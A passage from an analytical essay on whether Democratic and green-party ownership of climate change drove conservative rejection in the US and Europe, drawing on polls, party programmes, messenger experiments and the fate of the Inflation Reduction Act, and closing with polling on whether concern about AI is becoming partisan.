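Mockery of this kind may be the missing step in the ownership account, because it turns an association with Gore into a reason for doubt. Without Gore, opponents could still have pointed to the cost of the policies and the uncertainties in the research. They would probably have fought binding limits just as hard, but they might have taken longer to win over ordinary voters, and fewer of those voters might have come to doubt that the planet was warming.

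Two climate policies failed despite having Republican sponsors, which is some further evidence that conservatives would have rejected climate action whoever championed it. George W. Bush dropped his campaign promise on greenhouse gases within months of taking office. Bob Inglis, the congressman who had once opposed climate action because Gore supported it, later advocated a carbon tax and lost his party's primary election in 2010. But Tea Party activists were challenging Republicans that year for many other departures from the party line. Stecuła and colleagues also report that in the few cases where Republican leaders became more accepting of climate science or climate policy, Republican voters seemed to do the same.

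Both men also acted after the parties' voters had begun to divide, when many Republicans already regarded limits on emissions as a Democratic cause. No Republican president pressed for binding limits on greenhouse gases in the late 1980s or early 1990s, when Republican voters were still as worried about climate change as other voters.

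## Have conservatives elsewhere rejected climate change where the left owns it?

If the left's ownership of the issue drives conservatives away, they should doubt climate change most in countries where green parties took it up early and won many votes. Germany is the obvious test case, because its Greens centered their 1990 national campaign on the greenhouse effect and other environmental threats, and joined governing coalitions in 1998 and 2021. The United States has never had an influential green party, although the Democrats came to own the issue there.

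In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether climate change was a major threat to their country. In 15 of those countries, people on the left were clearly more likely than people on the right to say it was (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025, *International Opinion on Global Threats*). The table gives the percentages for the ten countries with the widest gaps. In the United States, "left" means people who call themselves liberal and "right" means conservatives.

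| Country | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 84 | 20 | 64 |
| Australia | 84 | 37 | 47 |
| Poland | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Canada | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Netherlands | 90 | 51 | 39 |
| Germany | 83 | 49 | 34 |
| Spain | 90 | 59 | 31 |
| France | 91 | 68 | 23 |
| Britain | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Sweden | 75 | 54 | 21 |

American liberals and left-wing Germans were almost equally worried. The left-right gap is wider in the United States because only 20% of American conservatives saw climate change as a major threat, compared with 49% of right-wing Germans. If strong green parties put conservatives off, one would expect the opposite, since the Greens are stronger in Germany.

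The other countries show no clear pattern either. Germany and Sweden have long had strong green parties, and their average gap is 27.5 points. The average is almost the same, 26.5 points, for Spain, which has not had a strong green party, and Britain, where the Greens did poorly in general elections for decades. Poland has a very wide gap without a strong green party. Australia fits the claim better, since it has both an established green party and a right that is skeptical about climate change.

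In an earlier survey, in 2021, Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they live and work to limit climate change. Heninger reports that the American gap was almost twice as wide as any other, and that seven countries, including Britain, France and Spain, had no significant gap. All three have clear gaps in the table above, so the result depends heavily on the question. Heninger also found no correlation, across 14 countries, between the size of this gap and how much conflict people saw between supporters of different parties, so hostility between parties is not enough to make climate change divisive.

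### How much two countries can show

Comparing Germany with the United States is enough to disprove the strong claim that early ownership by the left always leads to deep rejection on the right. But the comparison cannot rule out some effect in Germany. For example, if 60% of right-wing Germans would have seen climate change as a major threat had the Greens never existed, the party would have reduced concern on the right by 11 points, and Germany would still look much less divided than the United States.

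The German and American party systems also differ. Republicans have one serious opponent, the Democrats, who own climate change as an issue. The CDU's main rival for most of its history was the Social Democrats, and the CDU has governed several German states with the Greens. A CDU voter could therefore associate climate change with the Greens without associating it with her party's main rival. Ownership may repel conservatives only when the owner is their main opponent, and Germany is a poor test of that possibility.

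German conservatives also heard a different message from their leaders than American conservatives did. Kohl's cabinet adopted an emissions target months before the Greens' 1990 campaign, while Sununu was suppressing discussion of global warming in the White House. Conservatives taking cues from their own party would therefore explain the contrast between the two countries at least as well as issue ownership would.

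Part of the German right rejects climate concern. Among Germans with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, only 25% call climate change a major threat, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. But the AfD was founded in 2013, more than twenty years after the Greens' climate campaign. If the association with the Greens had been enough to repel conservatives, doubters would probably have found a party that shared their view sooner. Many AfD supporters may have first backed the party because of immigration and adopted its view of climate change afterwards.

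### Where party gaps have grown

A single survey shows how wide the gaps are, but not when they opened. Caldwell and colleagues used International Social Survey Programme data from 1993 to 2020, including the 36 countries with results from at least two of its four rounds on the environment. The surveys asked how dangerous people thought climate change was and whether they would accept much higher prices, much higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment.

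Comparing Democrats with Republicans is simple, but many countries have five or more parties. The researchers therefore calculated how much of the variation in people's answers they could predict from the party each person supported. This method does not assume that doubt always lies on the right. The score is close to 0 if party support doesn't help predict the answers, and would be 1 if each party's supporters all gave the same answer and the parties differed.

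The link between party and concern about climate change clearly grew stronger in 14 countries. Five were English-speaking (the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Britain), and the other nine were in western Europe (Germany, Switzerland, Denmark, Spain, Finland, France, Iceland, Norway and Sweden). The link stayed weak in the other 22 countries, which included most of the formerly communist countries as well as Japan, Mexico and the Philippines.

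This broadly fits the ownership claim, because many of the countries where the link grew have prominent green parties and most of those where it stayed weak do not. But the countries where it grew are also mostly rich democracies that have argued for decades about costly climate policies. The link grew most steeply in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and only the last two have established green parties.

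The researchers then repeated the calculation with only three groups: supporters of green parties, supporters of right-wing populist parties and everyone else. In Germany, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland, these groups accounted for nearly all the growth on climate concern. In the United States and Britain they accounted for almost none, so the growth there came from supporters of the main parties.

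In Germany, the large conservative party's supporters did not move far from other mainstream voters during the three decades in which the Greens owned the issue. This is stronger evidence against the claim than the 2025 survey, but scores of this kind can rise without anyone changing their mind, as a hypothetical example shows.

| Party | Worried before | Not worried before | Worried after | Not worried after |
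|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 30 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Conservatives | 30 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Greens | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Populist right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There are 60 worried voters and 40 unworried ones both before and after the new parties appear. The score rises from 0 to about 0.22 because the Greens attract worried voters and the populists attract unworried ones. The share of Conservatives who are worried even rises, from 60% to 62.5%, because some unworried voters leave. The CDU may have kept its reputation for moderation partly in this way.

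Caldwell and colleagues also looked for signs that belief in free markets caused the party gaps. If it did, people's views on climate change should have become linked to their views on private enterprise and income inequality about as fast as to their party. That happened in the United States, Canada and Spain. In most other countries the link to economic views grew more slowly, so belief in free markets cannot explain most of the party gap there. It may explain a good deal of the gap in the United States, although Republicans could also have taken both sets of views from their party.

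The partisan gaps also concern different questions. In every English-speaking country that Caldwell and colleagues studied, party predicted how dangerous people thought climate change was better than it predicted their willingness to pay for environmental protection. In western Europe, party was the better predictor of willingness to pay. European conservatives and populists therefore seem to disagree with the left mainly over the cost of remedies.

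### Left-wing identity and worry in Europe

The best European evidence that climate change is associated with the left comes from the European Social Survey, which interviewed people face to face in late 2016 and early 2017. Fisher, Kenny and colleagues (2022), in *The politicisation of climate change attitudes in Europe*, analysed about 24,000 responses from 15 western countries and 8,000 from six in central and eastern Europe. Respondents said whether they thought natural processes or human activity caused climate change, how worried they were about it, and where they placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

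In western Europe, people further to the right were less worried about climate change and less inclined to blame human activity for it. Their other opinions could explain this pattern. Adjusting for views on reducing income differences, women's right to jobs, adoption by gay couples and immigration from poorer countries removed about half of the relationship. The odds of giving a more worried answer were about two-thirds lower at the far right of the scale than at the far left before the adjustment, and about 40% lower after it.

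Among Danes who agree on all four of those subjects, those who call themselves right-wing worry less about the climate, on average, than those who call themselves left-wing. Seeing climate change as a left-wing issue would produce this gap, because it gives people who think of themselves as right-wing a reason not to worry, whatever their other opinions.

Party choice mattered as well. The table shows how voters for five kinds of party answered, in percentages.

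| Voted for | Very or extremely worried | Humans mainly or entirely responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 56 | 67 |
| Social Democrats | 38 | 49 |
| Christian parties | 34 | 45 |
| Conservatives | 26 | 39 |
| Populist right | 20 | 35 |

In western Europe, voters for mainstream conservative parties worried less about climate change than Social Democratic voters with the same left-right position and values. Voters for Christian parties, a group that usually includes Germany's CDU, did not differ significantly from Social Democratic voters in how much they worried. When left-right position and values were held equal, conservative and populist-right voters also did not differ significantly from Social Democratic voters in what they thought caused climate change. So the part of conservative opinion that values and ideology don't explain is lower worry more than rejection of the science.

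Fisher and colleagues make no claim about causes, and several other processes could produce these results. People who don't worry about the climate may call themselves right-wing for that reason. Conservative voters may have followed their own party's leaders. Four questions also cannot capture every difference between left and right. Kulin et al. (2020), using European Social Survey data from 2016, found that people with nationalist views were more likely to doubt climate change and oppose taxes on fossil fuels. Nationalism mattered more than left-right ideology for opinions on such policies.

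Material interests are another possible explanation. *Far right against green* attributes the backlash to people who stand to lose from environmental policies and describes a divide between green voters in large cities and far-right voters in rural and remote areas. Fisher and colleagues found that adjusting for income, education, age and sex made little difference to their results, but those measures are weak indicators of whether someone needs a car to get to work.

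Conservatives may oppose climate policies both because the left proposes them and because they dislike the policies themselves. In *Climate policies for conservatives*, a Swedish interview from the Institute for Futures Studies, the interviewee calls it natural for the right to oppose the left's environmental proposals "for identity-political reasons", but adds that the left designs those proposals around its own values and ignores conservative ones.

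Central and eastern Europe offer a useful comparison because parties there had generally put less emphasis on the environment. Left-right position did not predict beliefs about the cause of climate change in any of the six countries studied. This fits the claim that conservatives reject climate change where the left has made the issue its own. It fits equally well with the explanation that voters take cues from their parties, because conservative leaders who ignore an issue give their voters no reason to reject it. But people further to the right worried less about climate change across the region, even after the researchers allowed for their other values, which is harder to reconcile with either explanation. The comparison is also limited because "left" and "right" mean something different in countries with a communist past.

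Poland has since become evidence against the claim that conservatives turn away from climate change because the left owns the issue. The share of right-wing Poles who call climate change a major threat fell from 63% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to Poushter and colleagues, even though green politicians have little power there. Pew switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews between the two surveys, which may account for some of the drop.

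### What conservative parties promised

Voters' opinions matter less if conservative parties adopt climate policies anyway. Båtstrand (2015) compared the election programmes of the main conservative parties in nine countries. According to Pacific Standard's *On Climate Change, the GOP Is an Outlier*, only the US Republicans denied that climate change was a problem, and only the Republicans and Australia's Liberals strongly opposed regulating or taxing carbon.

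The other seven parties mostly accepted some government intervention. The British Conservatives proposed a minimum carbon price and a public bank for green investment, and Sweden's Moderates called emissions trading the main weapon against greenhouse gases. New Zealand's National Party promised that the country would do its "fair share" but gave few details. Båtstrand concluded that climate change was an issue with several dimensions rather than a left-wing issue.

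Båtstrand also found that conservative parties in countries with large coal reserves tended to prefer technical solutions over a rapid switch to renewable energy. Germany's CDU, for example, supported "clean coal". But coal cannot explain why the Republicans went further than the CDU, and Canada's Conservatives proposed moving away from fossil fuels despite the country's large reserves. Even the Republican position was perhaps closer to neglect than denial. Skeptical Science's *The Republican Party stands alone in climate denial* quotes Båtstrand as writing that the party seemed to treat climate change "as a non-issue".

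Election programmes show what parties promised, which can differ from what they do or what their voters want, so candidates' own opinions may be a better guide. *A polarized climate?* (2015) compared candidates and voters from the two largest parties in each of 15 developed countries and found that Danish candidates disagreed most about climate change and the environment. Where candidates were divided, voters usually were too. But countries with deeper divisions did not have less effective climate policies, and may have had more effective ones.

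Conservative parties in Europe have become more hesitant about climate policy since Båtstrand's study. In *From Green Crap to Net Zero*, Carter and Pearson (2022) describe the British Conservatives as internally divided, with a mixed record between 2015 and 2022. In September 2023 the Conservative government delayed some climate measures because of their cost, but insisted it was still committed to tackling climate change. Pearson also studied Germany's CDU, Sweden's Moderates and the Spanish and Austrian People's Parties, and found that such parties are often wary of policies that would transform people's lives and would rather rely on technology.

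Much of the pressure on mainstream conservatives comes from further right. Dickson and Hobolt analysed nearly half a million press releases from 76 parties in nine European democracies. They argue that radical-right parties attack climate measures that the mainstream parties agree on, using climate policy as a *wedge issue*, one that can split a rival's supporters. This strategy depends on mainstream conservatives having accepted climate policy. A German voter who turns to the AfD over the cost of a new heating system may be rejecting the CDU's position as well as the Greens'.

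## Can an owned issue be shared or given up?

Conservative parties in Britain, Germany and Sweden adopted climate policies although their rivals owned the issue. A few American Republicans have tried to do the same since 2003, but their party has not followed. Researchers have tested whether conservative messengers can persuade Republican voters. Since 2025, Democrats have said much less about climate change, which could in principle weaken their ownership of the issue.

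### Republicans who took up the cause

In 2003 John McCain and Joe Lieberman, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked the Senate to vote on a cap-and-trade scheme for greenhouse gases. The Senate rejected it 55 to 43. Democrats supported it 36 to 10 and Republicans opposed it 45 to 6, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003). Byrd and Hagel, who had sponsored the 1997 resolution on the Kyoto talks, both voted no. "You can only win by marshaling public opinion," McCain said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003). A revised version lost 60 to 38 in 2005.

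McCain, one of the best-known Republicans in the country, won over only five Republican colleagues. This suggests that senators cared more about the scheme, or the industries it threatened, than about who proposed it. But President Bush opposed the bill, so Republican senators had a cue from their own party to vote against it. Lieberman had also been Al Gore's running mate in 2000, so his involvement did little to separate the issue from Gore.

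Newt Gingrich, the former Republican speaker of the House, soon regretted appearing in a climate advertisement with a Democrat. Jackson (2011) traces his changes of position in *Gingrich On Climate Change*. In February 2007 Gingrich said he would "strongly support" mandatory limits on carbon with a trading system, if the government added tax incentives for new technology. That April he called for a "green conservatism" and agreed that the country should act urgently. In 2008 he sat on a sofa next to Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker, in the television advertisement, which called for action on climate change. Moorhead (2011) reports in *Pro-Perry super PAC says Gingrich teamed with Pelosi on global warming* that an organisation founded by Gore made the advertisement, and that Gore later said he had asked Gingrich to appear.

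Conservatives criticised Gingrich at once. In April 2008 he told his supporters there was no conclusive proof of global warming, and a year later he testified against the Democrats' emissions bill. When he ran for president, groups backing two of his Republican rivals used the advertisement against him, and the Romney campaign (2012) put out a press release called *Newt & Nancy's Loveseat*. Gingrich said appearing with Pelosi was the "dumbest single thing" he had done in years. He said she had become "so radioactive" that conservatives never heard his message.

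Gingrich was describing backlash, and he had seen the reaction himself. But blaming Pelosi also spared him from explaining why he had changed his mind about the policy. In Merkley and Stecula's experiment, Republicans did not become more doubtful when they learned that both parties supported climate science. The advertisement was a weaker signal because it showed agreement from one Republican, not from his party.

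Arnold Schwarzenegger had more success as the Republican governor of California. In 2006 he signed a law that required the state to return to its 1990 level of emissions by 2020. However, he worked with a Democratic legislature, and he had first won office in a special election without a party primary, so he depended less on Republican activists than most politicians do. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) reports that many states passed clean energy and climate laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, often with support or even leadership from Republican officials. Several Republican-led states later rolled these programmes back.

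Bob Inglis did have to face Republican primary voters. In 2009 he proposed a carbon tax that would also apply to imports, with all the revenue returned to taxpayers so that the government would not grow. He also voted against the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill. Although he had gone a long way to meet conservative objections, he lost the Republican nomination for his seat the next year by 71% to 29%, a result he described to the Carnegie Council (2017) as a "spectacular face plant".

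Bob Inglis called his support for climate action his "most enduring heresy" in an interview with Breslow (2012). He thought voters had rejected it partly because the economy was bad and partly because some saw it as an affront to God's control over creation. He said it had also become convenient to call climate change "a Democrat idea" and to reject whatever Obama said, and that Gore remained a target of criticism for many conservatives.

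News reports at the time gave other reasons for the defeat. Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* (2010) said that his opponent, Trey Gowdy, had portrayed Inglis as a Washington insider, and mentioned environmental legislation only in passing. Fox News' *S.C. Congressman Bob Inglis Ousted in GOP Runoff* pointed to his vote for the 2008 bank bailout and his advice to turn off the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Inglis had voted against sending more troops to Iraq and still easily survived a primary challenge in 2008. The bailout, the carbon tax and the Tea Party all came between the two primaries, and nobody can say which of them lost him the most votes.

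Other Republicans tried again in larger groups. House Republicans began joining a bipartisan climate caucus in 2016 (Brugger and Davidson, 2025, *Where are the climate Republicans?*). John Curtis of Utah founded the Conservative Climate Caucus in 2021. Around that time John Barrasso, a senator from the coal state of Wyoming, said that Republican lawmakers all believed climate change was real, but by 2025 he was attacking Joe Biden for putting the climate before affordable energy. The conservative caucus still had 66 members in May 2026, but Davidson and Cama (2026), in *House conservative climate group leans into permitting*, say it has been "mostly silent" since Republicans took control of Congress and the presidency. The caucus's fundraising committee had collected only $54,000 in two years.

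Heather Reams, who runs a group that works with these Republicans, told Brugger and Davidson that nobody had survived becoming a target of President Trump. She asked why a member of Congress should take that risk over an issue that was not a top priority for voters. Her explanation does not depend on hostility to Democrats, since Republican politicians may privately accept climate science and still see nothing to gain from saying so.

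### Conservative messengers

Politicians who take up the issue risk losing their seats, but advertisements can use conservatives who are not running for office. Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested such advertisements in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021), which The Journalist's Resource describes. They chose two competitive congressional districts, near St. Louis and Atlanta, and randomly divided the postcodes in each into two groups. For a month in the summer of 2019, people in one group saw online videos about climate change from Inglis and three others: a retired air force general, an evangelical Christian scientist and the Republican head of a think tank. Each person saw about seven videos on average.

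The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from the postcodes that had received the videos. The table gives the results for the 540 Republicans as percentages.

| Belief | No videos | Videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 33 | 40 | 7 |
| Humans are causing it | 19 | 29 | 10 |
| It will harm future generations | 25 | 41 | 16 |

These are large effects for a month of online advertising. With about 270 Republicans in each group, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 7-point difference could be due to chance, but the 16-point difference is much too large to be. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this because the researchers assigned whole postcodes instead of individuals. They did not measure how long the effects lasted. In the party-cue experiment that included a second interview three days later, about half the effect had already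 gone.

Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) analysed the same data in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*. They reproduced the 7-point gain among Republicans but reported that the videos had backfired among white, middle-aged people. They also used a computer model to identify the tenth of respondents likely to react worst and the tenth likely to react best. People who had received the videos were 45 points less likely to say that warming was happening in the first group, and 64 points more likely in the second.

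Both figures are probably far too large. Harinen and colleagues created 1,000 artificial samples by drawing people from the data with repeats allowed, then split each sample into one part for building the model and another for testing it. As a result, more than half of the people in a typical test would also have been used to build the model. A simpler calculation in their paper avoids this problem and shows no clear backfire. White respondents who received the videos were only 1 point less likely to believe in warming. Among people aged 55 to 64, the drop was 8 points, with a standard error of about 5.

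A more serious limitation is that every video featured a conservative or someone conservatives might trust. Nobody saw the same videos with a Democrat or an unknown presenter, so the results cannot show how much the messengers mattered and how much the information did.

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, compared messengers. After a pilot study with 970 people, they recruited 1,338 people online and had them read an article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus. Some read only the article. The rest also read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. In The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), they report that Republicans and independents responded best to the Republican correction. On whether climate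 change is serious, it did up to 15% better than the scientists' correction.

The Democratic correction worked less well, but people who read it were still slightly more likely to accept climate change than people who read only the misinformation. This is evidence against a strong version of the backlash claim, though an average across all readers could hide a small backlash among committed Republicans.

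Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans persuade people because they rarely defend climate science and risk political harm when they do, and they cite Inglis's defeat as an example. If so, that risk makes these messengers effective but also keeps them scarce. Republican messengers also sometimes fail. Zhou's fictional Republican congressman persuaded nobody, and Rode and Ditto concluded that the experiments they reviewed had, as a whole, very limited success in changing people's views or narrowing the partisan divide. Their review also describes a study in which new wording for a carbon emissions policy raised support in a survey but made no difference when people voted.

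### When Democrats went quiet

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 after barely mentioning climate change. Harder (2026) reports in *Democrats' blue wave leaves climate behind* that they campaigned overwhelmingly on the cost of living, including fuel prices and electricity bills. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had co-written the Green New Deal, a plan to remake the economy around clean energy, but played it down when he ran for re-election. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York pushed to weaken parts of her state's climate law. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising both to protect oil and gas jobs and to expand renewable energy.

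Climate groups were already playing down climate change in their political advertising in 2024. Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced ‘Climate Hushing’* analysed press releases from members of Congress and found that Democrats were mentioning climate change less and had turned to energy costs. According to ABC News' *The Earth is sizzling, but climate isn't a hot topic for Democrats* (2026), the Sunrise Movement, which had mobilised young people over global warming, switched in late 2025 to a broader campaign against Trump.

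Some Democrats were following explicit advice. In a 2025 report, the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, told the party not to say "climate change". It had found that voters in closely contested states agreed that climate change was a problem but did not treat it as a priority. According to Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?*, it also found that people strongly associated the words "climate" and "climate change" with Democrats. Searchlight was advising Democrats to drop the words because of something very close to associative ownership. Its vice-president, Tré Easton, said dropping them was a way to elect Democrats who care about the climate.

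Opponents of this advice argue that the issue wins votes. *Conventional wisdom says climate change is a losing issue for Trump opponents* (Yoder, 2026) collects their evidence. In a survey of 5,000 people around the 2024 election, swing voters, by a margin of 21 points, counted American efforts against climate change as a reason to vote for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. A study co-written by the economist Matt Burgess estimated that Republicans would have gained about 3 points in the 2020 presidential election if climate change had not been an issue, perhaps enough to win. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger adds that a party has to keep talking about a problem to build support for solving it.

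The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An issue can win a candidate a few votes whenever it comes up and still be a poor use of limited airtime if talking about prices would win more. The Democrats' victory in 2026 does not settle the argument, because voters were angry about the cost of living. If Burgess is right, Democrats have a good reason not to share climate change with Republicans, because they would lose the votes they gain from owning the issue.

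Both sides are mostly arguing about how Democrats can win elections, which is a separate question from whether the party's silence on climate change makes Republicans less hostile to climate action. So far there is little sign that it does. In March 2026 Gallup found Republican worry about climate change at a record low, and Pew found Republican views on the cause of warming almost unchanged since 2016. About six in ten Democratic voters called climate change a very big problem in April 2026, roughly the same share as in 2016.

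These polls are a poor test of whether Democratic silence can raise Republican concern, because Republican leaders kept attacking climate policy during that silence. Trump has called climate change a hoax, blocked wind farms and withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, and his party attacks the "Green New Scam". Republican voters therefore kept hearing from their own side that climate policy was a Democratic cause. If, for example, Democratic silence raised Republican concern by 3 points and Trump's attacks lowered it by 5, the polls would show a 2-point fall even though silence had helped.

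The silence was also short and incomplete. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who has given more than 300 speeches on climate change, refused to drop the subject, and many other Democrats still promoted clean energy as cheap energy. Voters who have associated the issue with Democrats for decades are unlikely to stop in two years. A better test would compare places where Democrats went quiet with similar places where they did not, at a time when Republican leaders were not campaigning against climate policy.

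Politicians sometimes support the same remedies as their opponents without taking up the issue of climate change. Egan and Mullin point out that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, committed billions of dollars to wetlands and flood protection without mentioning climate change. Rode and Ditto cite research in which Republicans supported a policy more when it was about air pollution or energy security instead of the climate. In 2026 members of both parties were working on a bill to speed up permits for energy projects of all kinds. It could help wind and solar power, but Harder notes that its effect on the climate could be significant "or not". A measure that doesn't mention climate change can help fossil fuels just as easily.

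### Is it a cost to have an owner?

Heninger argues that environmentalists lost more than they gained when their cause became partisan. More than 70% of each party's supporters favoured more environmental spending in 1990, but overall support fell as Republicans turned away. On four of Gallup's questions about global warming, national opinion was roughly flat between 2001 and 2021. Congress passed most of the country's major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s and far fewer afterwards. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to approve four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

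Policy also became unstable. Clinton's government negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, and George W. Bush abandoned it. Obama joined the Paris agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Companies that build power stations to last for decades cannot plan around a policy that changes with each president.

Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway. Congress had already passed the basic laws on air and water by 1990, so fewer remained to be written, and the parties came to disagree about nearly everything, not just the environment. Heninger is also measuring the harm done by conflict between the parties, which is different from the harm done by one party owning an issue. Democrats own health care too, yet most Americans still wanted the country to spend more on it.

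Egan and Mullin argue that a party committed to an issue it owns can achieve things a divided Congress cannot. In 2009 Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses, but more than one in six House Democrats voted against the party's cap-and-trade bill. It needed Republican votes to pass the House, and it died in the Senate in 2010. By 2022 Democrats were more united on climate change and gave it higher priority. They passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy largely through tax credits, without any Republican votes. The Senate was split 50–50, so they needed every Democratic senator, including Joe Manchin from the coal state of West Virginia. Egan and Mullin call the act the most consequential federal climate law up to that time.

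They also thought such a law could survive a change of government. Four solidly Republican states, Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, had 38% of the country's clean power capacity. Workers and business owners there would have reason to defend the subsidies, and their representatives would have to weigh those interests against the party's position.

Republicans in Congress faced that choice in 2025. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, 21 House Republicans signed a letter in March asking their leaders to preserve the tax credits, and 14 of them repeated their support in May. The House then voted 215 to 214 for a bill that cancelled or phased out nearly all of the law. Thirteen of the 14 voted for it, and the other missed the vote but had meant to support it. A no vote from any one of the 13 would have defeated the bill. Buddy Carter of Georgia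 voted for the bill, though his district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs tied to the law.

The Senate softened the bill before it became law in July 2025. Brugger and Davidson report that the final version phased out the credits for wind and solar power but kept those for geothermal energy, hydrogen and nuclear power. An amendment to scrap the wind and solar credits outright failed 79 to 21, so most Republican senators did not want to go that far. Andrew Garbarino, one of the House Republicans who had asked to keep the credits, says that without their work Congress would have repealed everything immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Bill Repealing Biden-Era Energy Rebates Passes House* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the House also voted to take back unspent money for state energy efficiency programmes, but that bill still needed the Senate's approval.

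Democrats' ownership of the issue therefore led to the country's largest climate law, but they could not protect its main subsidies for even three years. A law with broad support in both parties would probably have lasted longer, as the 1990 law on acid rain and smog has. But Democrats did not reject a bipartisan climate law to keep the issue for themselves. When McCain proposed a bipartisan bill in 2003, most Democratic senators voted for it and nearly nine in ten Republican senators voted against it.

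## Is concern about AI risk being claimed by one political camp?

People worry about artificial intelligence (AI) for many reasons, including job losses, fake videos and the possibility of losing control of systems more capable than humans. Politicians have argued about these dangers for only a few years. Heninger, who traced how environmentalism became partisan, has compared the AI safety movement to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate campaigning in the 1980s, when much of the public was still undecided. He thinks the movement's supporters can still avoid tying it to one party.

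Most supporters of each party want more regulation of AI. But since 2024 Democrats have become more suspicious of the industry than Republicans, and President Trump has attacked people who warn of disaster. Polls differ widely on how far apart the parties are, partly because they measure different things: how much people worry about AI, whether they like the companies that build it, whether they want the government to regulate it, and which party they trust to handle it.

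### Worry about AI

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to say it did, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025).

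The national share of people more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between 2023 (52%) and 2025 (50%), so Republicans must have become less worried while Democrats became more worried. If the two groups were equally large, the Republican share fell from roughly 60% and the Democratic share rose from roughly 45%. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the national share was 52% again in June 2026, and that only 9% were more excited than concerned.

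This looks like 1990, when Republicans and Democrats worried equally about global warming. Equal figures can reflect lasting agreement or a moment when two trends cross, and a later poll suggests the trends were crossing. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A year earlier, the parties had been much closer on what sounds like a more extreme question, whether AI would threaten the future of humanity. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought it would.

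The three polls used different questions, so the change between them may be smaller than it looks. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that the wording strongly affected the results. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people took it, including 37% in Pew's latest survey. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

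Fears of losing work to AI have also begun to divide the parties. Using a Gallup panel of workers, Bloom and Makridis's *The Politics of AI* (2026) found no clear party difference through 2025 in how likely people thought AI was to displace them. By early 2026, a gap of 4.2 points had appeared. In a survey from the same months, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). This gap may be larger partly because people can worry about an event they think unlikely.

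Bloom and Makridis found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, so Democrats' worry about AI does not come from avoiding it. The difference in use disappeared once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education, which means it reflects the jobs people hold more than their politics.

### Trust in companies and regulators

Republicans and Democrats distrusted AI companies equally in 2024. Two years later, Democrats distrusted them more, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The table gives the percentages who had little or no confidence in each group.

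| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

The change of president probably explains most of the first row. Joe Biden was in office in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and each party's supporters trust a government more when their own party runs it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether people want regulation. Democrats have the least confidence in the government as a regulator but are the most eager for it to act.

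Opinion of private companies shifted in the same direction, although a change of president is a less obvious reason to think differently about them. The Axios Harris poll ranks the reputations of well-known companies. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, Axios reported that May. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured his supporters.

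Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had a gap of only 1 point, although it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans were simply copying the president's likes and dislikes, they should have rated Anthropic lower. But many people may not have followed the dispute.

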